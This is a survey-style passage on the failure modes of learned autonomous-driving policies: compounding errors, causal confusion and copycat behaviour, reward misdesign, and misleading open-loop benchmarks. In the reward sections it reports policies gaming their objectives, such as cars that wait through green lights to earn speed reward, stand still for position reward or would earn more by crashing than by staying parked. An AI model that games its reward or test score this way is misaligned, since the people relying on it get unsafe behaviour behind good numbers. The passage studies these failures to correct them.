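| Plain cloning | 0 |
| Cloning with altered paths | 10, all at lower speeds |
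| Altered paths and penalties | 10, all at lower speeds |
| Altered paths and penalties, with less weight on imitation | 20 |

Altered examples clearly helped, but full recovery also required changing the network's training objective. That change also seemed to help in the parked-car scenarios, where every version except the final one hit the parked car about half the time. The final version, which ignored the imitation score on a random half of its training examples, collided in 10% of scenarios. It also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

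On 10,000 recordings of ordinary driving, plain cloning predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version. Anyone choosing between them with an open-loop test would therefore have picked the network that could not recover.

### When the growth is slower, and when it is faster

The T²ε bound uses only the error rate per step and doesn't account for how mistakes are distributed across runs. Until the network first disagrees with the expert, both have seen exactly the same things, so the extra cost is at most T times the chance of at least one mistake in a run. If the mistakes in the running example are scattered across runs, that chance is about 0.1 and the bound is again 10. If they all fall in one run out of a thousand, the chance is 0.001 and the bound is only 0.1.

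Foster, Block and Misra (2024) built on this point in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the expert's action. They proved that the chance of any mistake in a run then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are. The gap between the network's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with T, the length of a run, and in general DAgger cannot do better.

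This requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and the same network, or at least shared weights, at every step. Most driving networks meet the last condition, but human drivers vary in how they respond to the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert varies in this way, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow with T². They also warn that their result may not capture some practical benefits of DAgger when no candidate policy matches the expert.

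A network can match a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always differ slightly from the human's. If every difference counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of the errors instead. They proved that for some systems, the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For instance, if each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

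This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade by themselves. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings, where a correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. In a simulation based on this construction, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation alone, with at most a fixed kind of randomness. For unstable systems, it applies to every method that learns only from such recordings. But plain cloning can work if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out.

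*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that do not require going back to an expert repeatedly. One is to carry out several predicted actions before looking at the result. The paper's guarantee for this remedy covers only systems that settle by themselves. A car that has drifted does not return to its lane if the wheel is held straight, but a network that passes a path to a separate controller, as ChauffeurNet does, may come closer to meeting the condition.

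The other remedy is to disturb the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include corrections. This resembles the swerving that Pomerleau rejected, except that the labels record what the expert intended, so the learning can stay on. The method would still be dangerous in traffic. In one simulated running task, random disturbances did about as well as more elaborate methods with repeated rounds. The experiments used standard robot-learning tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about cars.

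A cloned driver does not always need special recovery examples. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one that was trained without synthetic recovery images but still drove for hours in the simulator and recovered from deviations. This driver received the path of its lane as an input, which probably made recovery easier than it would have been from images alone.

### Training on the system's own driving

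Despite these alternatives, much recent work has returned to DAgger's basic idea, using simulation instead of the road. *CRAFT* (2026) notes that training still relies largely on imitation near the expert's path, which leaves a policy fragile once its own small errors have moved the car off that path. It scores alternative futures from situations the policy has actually driven into, then corrects those scores using what happens when the policy drives on. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a first policy by imitation, then uses closed-loop reinforcement learning to train a second policy that adjusts the path points the first one predicts.

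Such training takes a lot of computation because, according to *OPTED* (2026), reinforcement learning needs a very large number of steps, and the simulator has to generate the car's camera images at each one. *OPTED* separates these two demands by using a teacher that does not need the images. The driving network, already trained on human recordings, then drives in reconstructed real scenes and learns from the teacher's labels, as in DAgger. This takes far fewer image-generating steps than reinforcement learning.

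Another option is to use the original recording to correct the model. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) does this for predicting the paths of vehicles. The model runs freely on its own predictions, and training compares its drifted output with what the recorded vehicle did next. Pomerleau's steering labels similarly led back to the human driver's path. Two earlier methods, CAT-K and RoaD, required the model to stay close to the recorded path throughout, which limits how much it can learn about large deviations.

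Self-play, as in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, can train a driving system without a human-driven path to return to, but then the reward has to define good driving.

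## When a driving network copies effects instead of causes

Unlike the grass beside ALVINN's highway, some unintended cues fail as soon as the network takes over, because the human driver's own actions had produced them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a brake light on the dashboard, which comes on when the driver brakes.

### The lamp and the pedestrian

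Two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A's images include the dashboard and its brake lamp. Network B's images have the dashboard blacked out. Both networks learn to predict the driver's braking well. On the road, B brakes for a pedestrian. A brakes only when the lamp is on, and the lamp stays off until A brakes. (This is a thought experiment, and de Haan and colleagues did not build the two networks.)

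Their causal diagram shows where the lamp's predictive power comes from. What happened a moment ago shapes everything in the current image, and part of the current image makes the driver act. This gives two chains with the same starting point:

earlier scene and earlier braking → lamp is on now

earlier scene and earlier braking → pedestrian is still ahead → driver brakes now

The lamp therefore predicts the braking without causing it. Statisticians call their shared cause a confounder, meaning something that influences two variables and so makes them vary together.

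When the lamp is on in the recordings, the probability that the driver is braking is close to 1. If a passenger switched the lamp on by hand, the probability of braking would be no higher than usual. Behaviour cloning estimates the first probability, but safe driving depends on the second, because once the network is driving, its own actions determine when the lamp lights up.

Extra information can make a cloned driver worse in this way. The network has to rely on the pedestrian when the dashboard is hidden, but a visible dashboard gives it a simpler predictor that is also more accurate on the recordings.

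### Better predictions, more collisions

Engineers normally test a trained network on recordings they held back from training. That test cannot reveal this fault, because the same human drove in those recordings and the lamp still came on whenever the driver braked. A network that relies on the lamp will pass, and may even score better than one that looks for pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues confirmed this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by giving the cloned player the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. Players with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as players without it, or never did as well. In Pong, they were better at predicting expert moves held back from training but scored fewer points. Nothing else in the set-up differed, so the extra input must have caused the difference.

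"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reprints driving results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's own past path. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
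| Perplexity on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that predicted better had nearly twice as many collisions, but the spreads overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It was de Haan and colleagues, not Wang and colleagues, who attributed the result to causal confusion. They point out that other teams had also seen driving get worse after adding past observations.

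### Cars that stop and never restart

A car's speed can mislead a driving network in the same way as the lamp. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the CARLA simulator on a camera image, the current speed and a route command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car with zero speed was usually waiting at a light or in a queue, and it was nearly always still waiting an instant later. The networks learned to link zero speed with no throttle. A car driven by one of these networks could stop at a red light and stay there after it turned green, because without throttle its speed remained zero. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

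A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the best networks had trained on 10 hours of driving, not 50 or 100, because the extra hours mostly repeated the same kinds of driving. Of two networks that differed only in the random seed for training, one hit other vehicles more often and the other ran out of time more often. Both behaviors apparently fit the recordings about equally well.

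As a remedy, the team also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image alone, so that it would learn visual signs of when to move, such as free space ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart, and Codevilla and colleagues do not consider the method a final solution.

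Even without a speed reading, a network can infer what the driver just did by comparing successive images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the driver switches from brake to throttle. If the recording has ten actions a second and covers half a minute of waiting and half a minute of driving, the policy makes one error in 600 actions, but it would never set off if it were controlling the car.

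Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can recover the previous action from its inputs. They tested for it in six simulated robots, not in cars. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. Clones that were much more predictable than their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

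### Steering towards points on a map

Around 2022, several cloned drivers trained without recovery examples completed most of their 1.5-kilometre test routes in the CARLA simulator, even though compounding errors should have made them drift off routes that long. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced this to the target points that the simulator supplies to guide the car. These are map positions in the middle of the lane, on average 30 metres apart.

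TransFuser, a learned driving system, was trained in two versions. One received target points, which are locations along the route, and the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", which don't indicate where the lane is. The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never took a wrong turn or strayed far from its lane. The version with commands completed 56% and made these errors 0.86 times per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to its training data did not raise its completion rate.

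This comparison showed that the target points mattered, but not how the network used them. To find out, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane in the simulator and looked at the path the network planned. In the scenes they show, the paths planned by TransFuser and a second system, LAV, led to the nearest target point. The expert in the recordings had always driven through these points, so heading for them agreed with the training data. The planned route had determined both the points and the expert's path, so the points, unlike the brake light, were not an effect of the driver's actions.

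When the next point on the route is close, steering toward it returns the car to the middle of the lane and corrects the accumulated error. But when the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane. In one such scene, TransFuser's map of the road surface was quite accurate, so the network had detected the road but did not use that information to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspect the cause is a step that averages the network's features over the whole scene and so loses information about where things are.

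Replacing that step with one that preserves positions raised route completion to 93% and cut collisions with poles and other fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Also training on shifted and rotated views reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The improved system still needs accurate target points, which CARLA always provides, and the tested cars drove below 35 kilometres per hour.

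### Finding the causes by experiment

If recordings cannot separate causes from their companions, experiments can. De Haan and colleagues treated each input as a possible cause of the expert's actions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network with a random selection of inputs switched off in each example, so that it could act on any set, and then let it act on different sets and recorded the total reward of each run. The probability of trying a set was proportional to

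exp(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ)

where Gᵢ is 1 if input i is on and 0 if it is off. The software re-estimated the weights w after each run, so that inputs which went with high rewards became more likely to stay on. On the two control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to keep the true causes and drop the previous action. In a second version, an expert labelled the situations in which the candidate policies disagreed most. This worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

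The method needs each input to represent one thing, but a camera pixel does not. For the games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Results got worse when the team deliberately mixed the inputs of one control task. Using the method on a real road would also mean letting the wrong candidates drive, including any that ignore pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues tested the method only on these simple tasks.

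Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, object that the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs and so takes too much computation for driving. The objection is somewhat too strong, since giving each input its own weight avoids trying every set, though it assumes that the inputs' effects add up. Their method compresses an overhead view of the scene into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values improve a prediction of the car's speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Only two met it. In CARLA, the resulting driver had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods.

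Those are large gains, but the test uses only recordings. It identifies true causes only if the data include everything that might influence the speed. A dashboard lamp that lights up just before the car slows down might well be mistaken for a cause. Samsami and colleagues also warn against judging a remedy by inertia alone, because a car that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but hits other cars more often.

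### Hiding the driver's past actions

If engineers suspect that information about the past is misleading a network, they can withhold it. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past path in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, because a network that sees this path may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The human driver in the recordings had always begun to brake, but when the network drives, it has to start braking itself. The network could still copy the past path in the other half of the examples. Random hiding helped in both of de Haan and colleagues' control tasks but in only one of their three games.

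Past images also carry information a driver needs, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. Two later methods try to remove only the harmful information. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the driver's previous action from the driving network's internal features, and trained the driving network to prevent this. The second network also received the current action, so training did not push the driving network to discard what the two actions had in common.

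Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed what the network learns from the past. One part of their system sees the past images and learns to predict only the change in the driver's action,

rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

where aₜ is the action at time t. Repeating the last action is no help in predicting this difference. A second part combines the features learned in this way with the current image and chooses the action. They compared the methods in CARLA on 25 routes through dense traffic, in several kinds of weather, and withheld the car's speed from all of them. The table gives the average number of successful runs.

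| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Current and past images | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Past images hidden at random | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Second network, as in Wen and colleagues | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Residual actions | 52.0 | 25.7 |

Unlike in Wang and colleagues' results, past images helped a lot in this test, because without them the network could not determine how fast anything was moving. Random hiding made little difference in the training town, and in the new town it did slightly worse than no hiding. Chuang and colleagues think that Wen and colleagues' method could not handle inputs as large as camera images.

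They also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the network's output was to keep going, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to be standing still. The ordinary network switched to stopping in 41% of cases, although nothing in the current image called for it. Residual actions reduced this to 16%, a clear improvement, but those decisions still depended on the false history. The method also works only against a cue engineers have already identified, the previous action.

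### Recording where drivers look

Human drivers could point out the causes themselves, but asking them at every moment would be far too slow. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded their eye movements instead. People drove in CARLA in front of an eye tracker, and the software turned their gaze into a map of the image that was bright where they had looked, including shortly before and after the current frame. Training then minimised

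L = L_BC + λ × L_gaze

where L_BC is the ordinary cloning error, L_gaze measures the mismatch between the driver's gaze map and the areas where the network's features are most active, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The finished network needs no eye tracker.

The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions, improved by 8.2% over plain cloning on familiar routes and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The 76% in the paper's abstract compares this gain with that of the next best method. The team had 71 minutes of driving data. They chose 10 of the benchmark's 44 tasks because these seemed most likely to produce causal confusion, so the average gain across all tasks may be smaller.

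Gaze is an imperfect guide to causes because drivers also look at things that don't affect their driving. A gaze map shows where in an image the driver looked, but not whether the network should rely on past information. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method does not address the copycat problem.

### One past, several destinations

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) still calls causal confusion a persistent challenge. Progress is hard to measure partly because, in ordinary recordings, a car's past largely determines where it goes next. Some planners therefore score well in open-loop tests without using a camera.

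Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore built a closed-loop test in which the same past motion can lead to different destinations. They started from 3,888 scenes in Waymo's public dataset, kept the first second of each car's path, and used the map to add other destinations within reach. Where the human had gone straight on, for example, the planner might also have to turn left. This produced about 9,100 tasks.

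A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes, where the software followed the planner's most probable path. In the extended set, the rate was 21% with the same method and 31% when the software instead chose whichever of the planner's six predicted paths ended nearest the destination. These drops reflect more than copying, because the planner does not receive the destination as an input, and no human had driven the added routes, some of which may be harder.

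Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with a second network that received the planner's internal features and the destination. The results on the extended set show a trade-off like the one Samsami and colleagues described:

| Outcome | Imitation | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 31% | 50% |
| Got stuck | 45% | 1% |
| Collided | 16% | 22% |
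| Left the road | 9% | 27% |

The combined system almost never got stuck, but nearly half of its runs ended in a collision or off the road.

### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent systems use vision-language models, which take in images or video and produce text. These models write out their reasoning before choosing an action. One hope is that they will focus on real causes if they reason about counterfactuals, such as whether an accident would have happened if a cyclist had not swerved. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this on videos of accidents and ordinary traffic. They trained five small models to describe each scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. A second version of each model also wrote a counterfactual explanation before it chose.

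The explanations made most of the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, answered correctly 46% of the time when the car should have stopped, up from 22%, but only 45% of the time when it should have kept its speed, down from 59%. It also recognised 76% of the accidents, up from 61%, but correctly identified only 33% of the accident-free videos, down from 49%. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of video went from 55% to 54%, so it had become more likely to report an accident but no better at telling whether one had happened. The shift towards caution persisted after further training with rewards.

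Oh and Lee then checked whether the models had based their choices on the right objects. The models gave most weight to much the same parts of the image with and without the explanations. Hiding the object that had caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one. People changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden. The tested models had between one and seven billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, although the shift towards caution was stronger in the larger models tested.

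## Rewards and test scores that favour bad driving

Engineers use rewards to train driving networks and test scores to decide which networks to keep. Worse driving can get a higher reward or test score, and sometimes a few lines of arithmetic can show this.

### The price of a crash

A reward that pays for progress and charges for collisions sets an exchange rate between the two, even if its designers never calculated it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated it for published rewards by comparing three trips: the car reaches its destination, drives well but crashes halfway, or stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car to the crash. If the total reward G puts the trips in the same order, there is a success rate p at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

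G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

A successful trip covers the whole route and a crash covers half of it, so the break-even distance per crash is

(p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for crossing junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds.

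| Trip | Points for time | Points for outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays put | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The break-even success rate is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 83%. That means five safe crossings for every crash, or one crash every 110 metres. A car that crashed slightly less often than this would earn more than one that never moved. The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view, where staying put would cost 3 points. If the crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even point falls to one crash every 47 metres.

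*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. To make that the break-even crash rate, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of about 75 million points instead of 10.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare the reward for crashing halfway along a route with the reward for staying parked. Crashing earned more under seven of the nine rewards, though one of the seven was for a racing game. In the reward that the makers of the CARLA simulator published in 2017, a car gained 1 point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, it earned 501 points for crashing halfway and none for staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car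 that crashed about once per kilometre scored the same as a parked one. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close such a large gap. The figures don't show that the rewards encouraged crashing. In the CARLA example, completing the route earns 1,003 points, twice as much as crashing halfway. A car that crashes loses the reward for the rest of the route, so the loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, and the reward gives it no incentive to refuse a trip that is too dangerous.

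Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, and a large penalty for each crash may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training, or starting with a network that already drives fairly well. They did not train a network to test either idea.

### Hints that become goals

An untrained network learns very little from a reward for reaching the destination, because it almost never gets there. Engineers therefore add terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One paper's reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over for someone behaving unpredictably at the roadside. In another, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded racing cars for staying near the centre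 of the track, and acknowledged that this kept the cars off the best racing line.

Passengers want both comfort and progress. If a reward leaves out comfort, training does not discourage jerky driving. But each added term needs a definition and a weight, and either can introduce a fault. Suppose a reward measures progress as the share of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average progress score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

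A comfort term can also penalise a necessary manoeuvre. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the scoring rules of nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, penalise hard braking and reward progress but do not penalise running red lights. A car can therefore score better by running a red light than by braking hard for it.

Designers usually set the reward weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a network, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and tried again. This catches obvious faults, but the final weights may suit only the training method and roads the designers used.

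In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report finding such a fault when they retrained Roach, a well-known planner for CARLA. At every step, the car is rewarded for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. The target at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably to catch the next red.

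### Paying only for the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's sum of terms with a reward based on one quantity, the percentage of the route completed:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t. Each factor p is 1 while the car follows a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 while it breaks the rule. A collision or another major violation ends the run, and T also subtracts one point for a collision or a red-light violation. A car can earn at most 100 points however long it drives, so it gains nothing by waiting at a light.

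This reward gives the network fewer hints, and at first the network learned less from it. The results changed when each training update used more simulated driving. The table shows the average driving score out of 100.

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates and Roach's reward, the cars stood still on many routes, which earned them reward for position and heading. Larger updates are useful because they let many computers gather experience at once. Jaeger and colleagues used them to train CaRL on 300 million steps in a week on one server, and its score rose to 64. A rule-based planner scored 73 on the same routes, but it had advance information about the type of hazard it would meet. On nuPlan, in traffic that reacts to the car, CaRL scored 90.6, the best result among the learned planners that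 Jaeger's team compared, while the leading rule-based planner scored 92.1.

Even this reward needed an extra term on nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. The team therefore added a small bonus for every moment without a serious violation.

CaRL's reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' comparison, because its formula gives 49 points (50 − 1) to a car that crashes halfway and none to a parked car. Yet in CARLA, CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. A reward can evidently produce much safer driving in simulation even if it gives the car no reason to stay parked when the risk is high. Jaeger and colleagues have not tested CaRL on a real car, and they set its comfort limits so wide that passengers might find the ride unpleasant.

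### Random weights for nine terms

GigaFlow, a system from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, uses a reward that they call minimalistic, although it has nine terms: goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and time. They gave each simulated driver random weights for many of these terms, rather than looking for one correct set, and the network received that driver's weights as an input. Some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic, so all of them had to learn to cope with bad driving. After training, the engineers could choose a driving style by setting the weights.

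One fault in the reward needed a different remedy. Training discounts future reward, so a car that waits at a red light loses some of the value of the rest of its trip. If that value is R, the wait lasts n steps, the discount is γ per step and the penalty for running the light is c, then running it pays whenever

c < (1 − γⁿ) × R

The longer a red light lasts, the more a car can gain by running it. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that cars with a substantial penalty for running them never gained by doing so. They report that the trained network also waited at the much longer red lights it sometimes met in benchmarks.

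GigaFlow outperformed the previous best systems on three benchmarks, including CARLA and nuPlan, without training on any of them. In a long simulation, its cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That is over three times the US average between police-reported crashes, but the comparison means little for real roads. The same network controlled every vehicle, with weights that made them all put safety first, and it received other vehicles' positions as data instead of finding them in camera images.

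When Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GigaFlow's approach with networks a tenth of the size, they got driving scores of 17 to 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, where GigaFlow had scored 92 to 99. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their networks. In about 16% of them, the car drove around the stop line in the oncoming lane. The rest occurred because their simulator penalised crossing the line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed legally but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. GigaFlow rarely ran red lights, although as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, its lights and penalty worked in much the same way as theirs. The two projects also differed in maps, network size and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show why GigaFlow avoided the problem.

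*SPACeR* (2025) also warns that drivers trained by self-play, with copies of themselves, may behave unpredictably and coordinate poorly with people. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a self-play driver scored 60 out of 100 in difficult traffic when the other cars used the network it had trained with. Its score fell to 47 among rule-based cars and 39 among replays of human drivers. The replayed cars could not react to it, which made that test harder.

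### Accurate predictions, poor driving

Developers who train driving networks on recordings usually compare them by their average error in open-loop tests. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well this error predicts driving quality. They trained a varied set of steering networks in the CARLA simulator, measured each network's error on recordings, and had each one attempt 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians. Error was only weakly related to driving quality. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and a network with a very low error could drive disastrously.

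Part of the reason is that an average ignores how errors add up. Suppose that two networks drive at 10 metres per second and are each wrong by one degree at every step. Network A's errors alternate between left and right, while network B always steers too far left. They have the same average error, but A weaves slightly and B leaves the road. One of the measures that Codevilla and colleagues tried therefore adds up the errors, with their signs, over several steps before taking the size of the total:

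|(a₁ − â₁)v₁ + (a₂ − â₂)v₂ + … |

Here a is the recorded steering angle, â is the predicted angle, and v is the speed. Over ten steps, the expression comes to 0 for A and 100 for B.

The best alternative measure correlated with driving quality over 60% more strongly than the usual squared error. Testing on images from side-facing cameras also strengthened the correlation, probably because these images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course. The correlation was weakest with the most common set-up, a single forward-facing camera and recordings of expert driving. These results come from one simulator, and the networks controlled only the steering. But the results agree with Waymo's experience with ChauffeurNet, where the version that predicted human paths better could not recover from a bad position.

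### A planner that cannot see

Five years later, open-loop error was still the usual way to compare end-to-end systems, mainly on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. A system had to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

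| System | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-Base, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Network without cameras | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| The same, without the command | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| The same, with past positions only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |

The network without cameras predicted the path more accurately than VAD-Base, a leading system at the time. Its collision rate was higher by only two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy because it would drive into anything in its way.

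The test allowed this for three reasons. Most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so a car's motion at one moment largely determined where it would be three seconds later. The turn command also contained part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds, the same period the network had to predict. And because the test was open-loop, the network's errors did not affect where the car went.

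The collision measure was also flawed because it divided the scene into squares half a metre wide and treated a whole square as occupied if an object covered part of it. By this measure, about 2% of the human drivers' paths ended in a collision, although none of the drivers had hit anything. When Zhai and colleagues reduced the squares to 10 centimetres, the false collisions disappeared from the example they show.

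This network was built to ignore the road, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that systems with cameras did something similar. When these systems also received the car's speed and other motion data, they relied mainly on that data and made little use of the camera images. This resembles the copycat problem, and the benchmark rewarded it. Li and colleagues proposed also measuring whether the predicted path stays on the road.

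Published nuScenes results can also be hard to compare. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that the code for VAD calculates error and collision rate differently from the code for UniAD, another leading system. Zhai and colleagues list an error of 1.03 metres for UniAD, but some of its apparent disadvantage may come from this difference in calculation. Their comparison with VAD is more reliable because they used the same evaluation code as VAD's developers.

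Researchers still report nuScenes results. The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends treating open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. It also describes a newer open-loop benchmark from Waymo that includes human ratings of driving paths, which allows for more than one good way to drive.

### Newer benchmarks

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, both from 2024, address different parts of the problem. NAVSIM keeps real camera images but scores a plan with a simple simulation instead of by its distance from the human's path. The simulation moves the car along its planned path for four seconds and checks whether it collides or leaves the road, how much progress it makes and how comfortable the ride is. The benchmark also leaves out most scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. But the other traffic follows the recording and the system gets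 no new images as it moves, so a network that drifts after ten seconds can still score well.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, with 220 short routes that each contain one difficult situation. Long routes can make the driving score almost meaningless, as a calculation by Jaeger and colleagues shows. They were checking a score of 56.8 reported for Think2Drive, a learned planner that handled 84% of individual situations. The official long routes contain about 90 situations each, and a typical violation multiplies the score by 0.65. If the car completes the route, the expected score is

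100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6

They concluded that the reported score probably came from different or modified routes. The same formula also rewards stopping early. If the situations are evenly spaced, a car that stops permanently after the first 17 completes 19% of the route and can expect a score of about 7, more than ten times what it could expect if it continued to the end.

Closed-loop tests based on real recordings can also reveal the human driver's choices to the system being tested. Waymo's public dataset lacks the route information a planner needs, so some teams have used the human driver's recorded path instead. According to Jaeger and colleagues, GigaFlow's test on this data revealed which lane the human had chosen, which may have raised its score.

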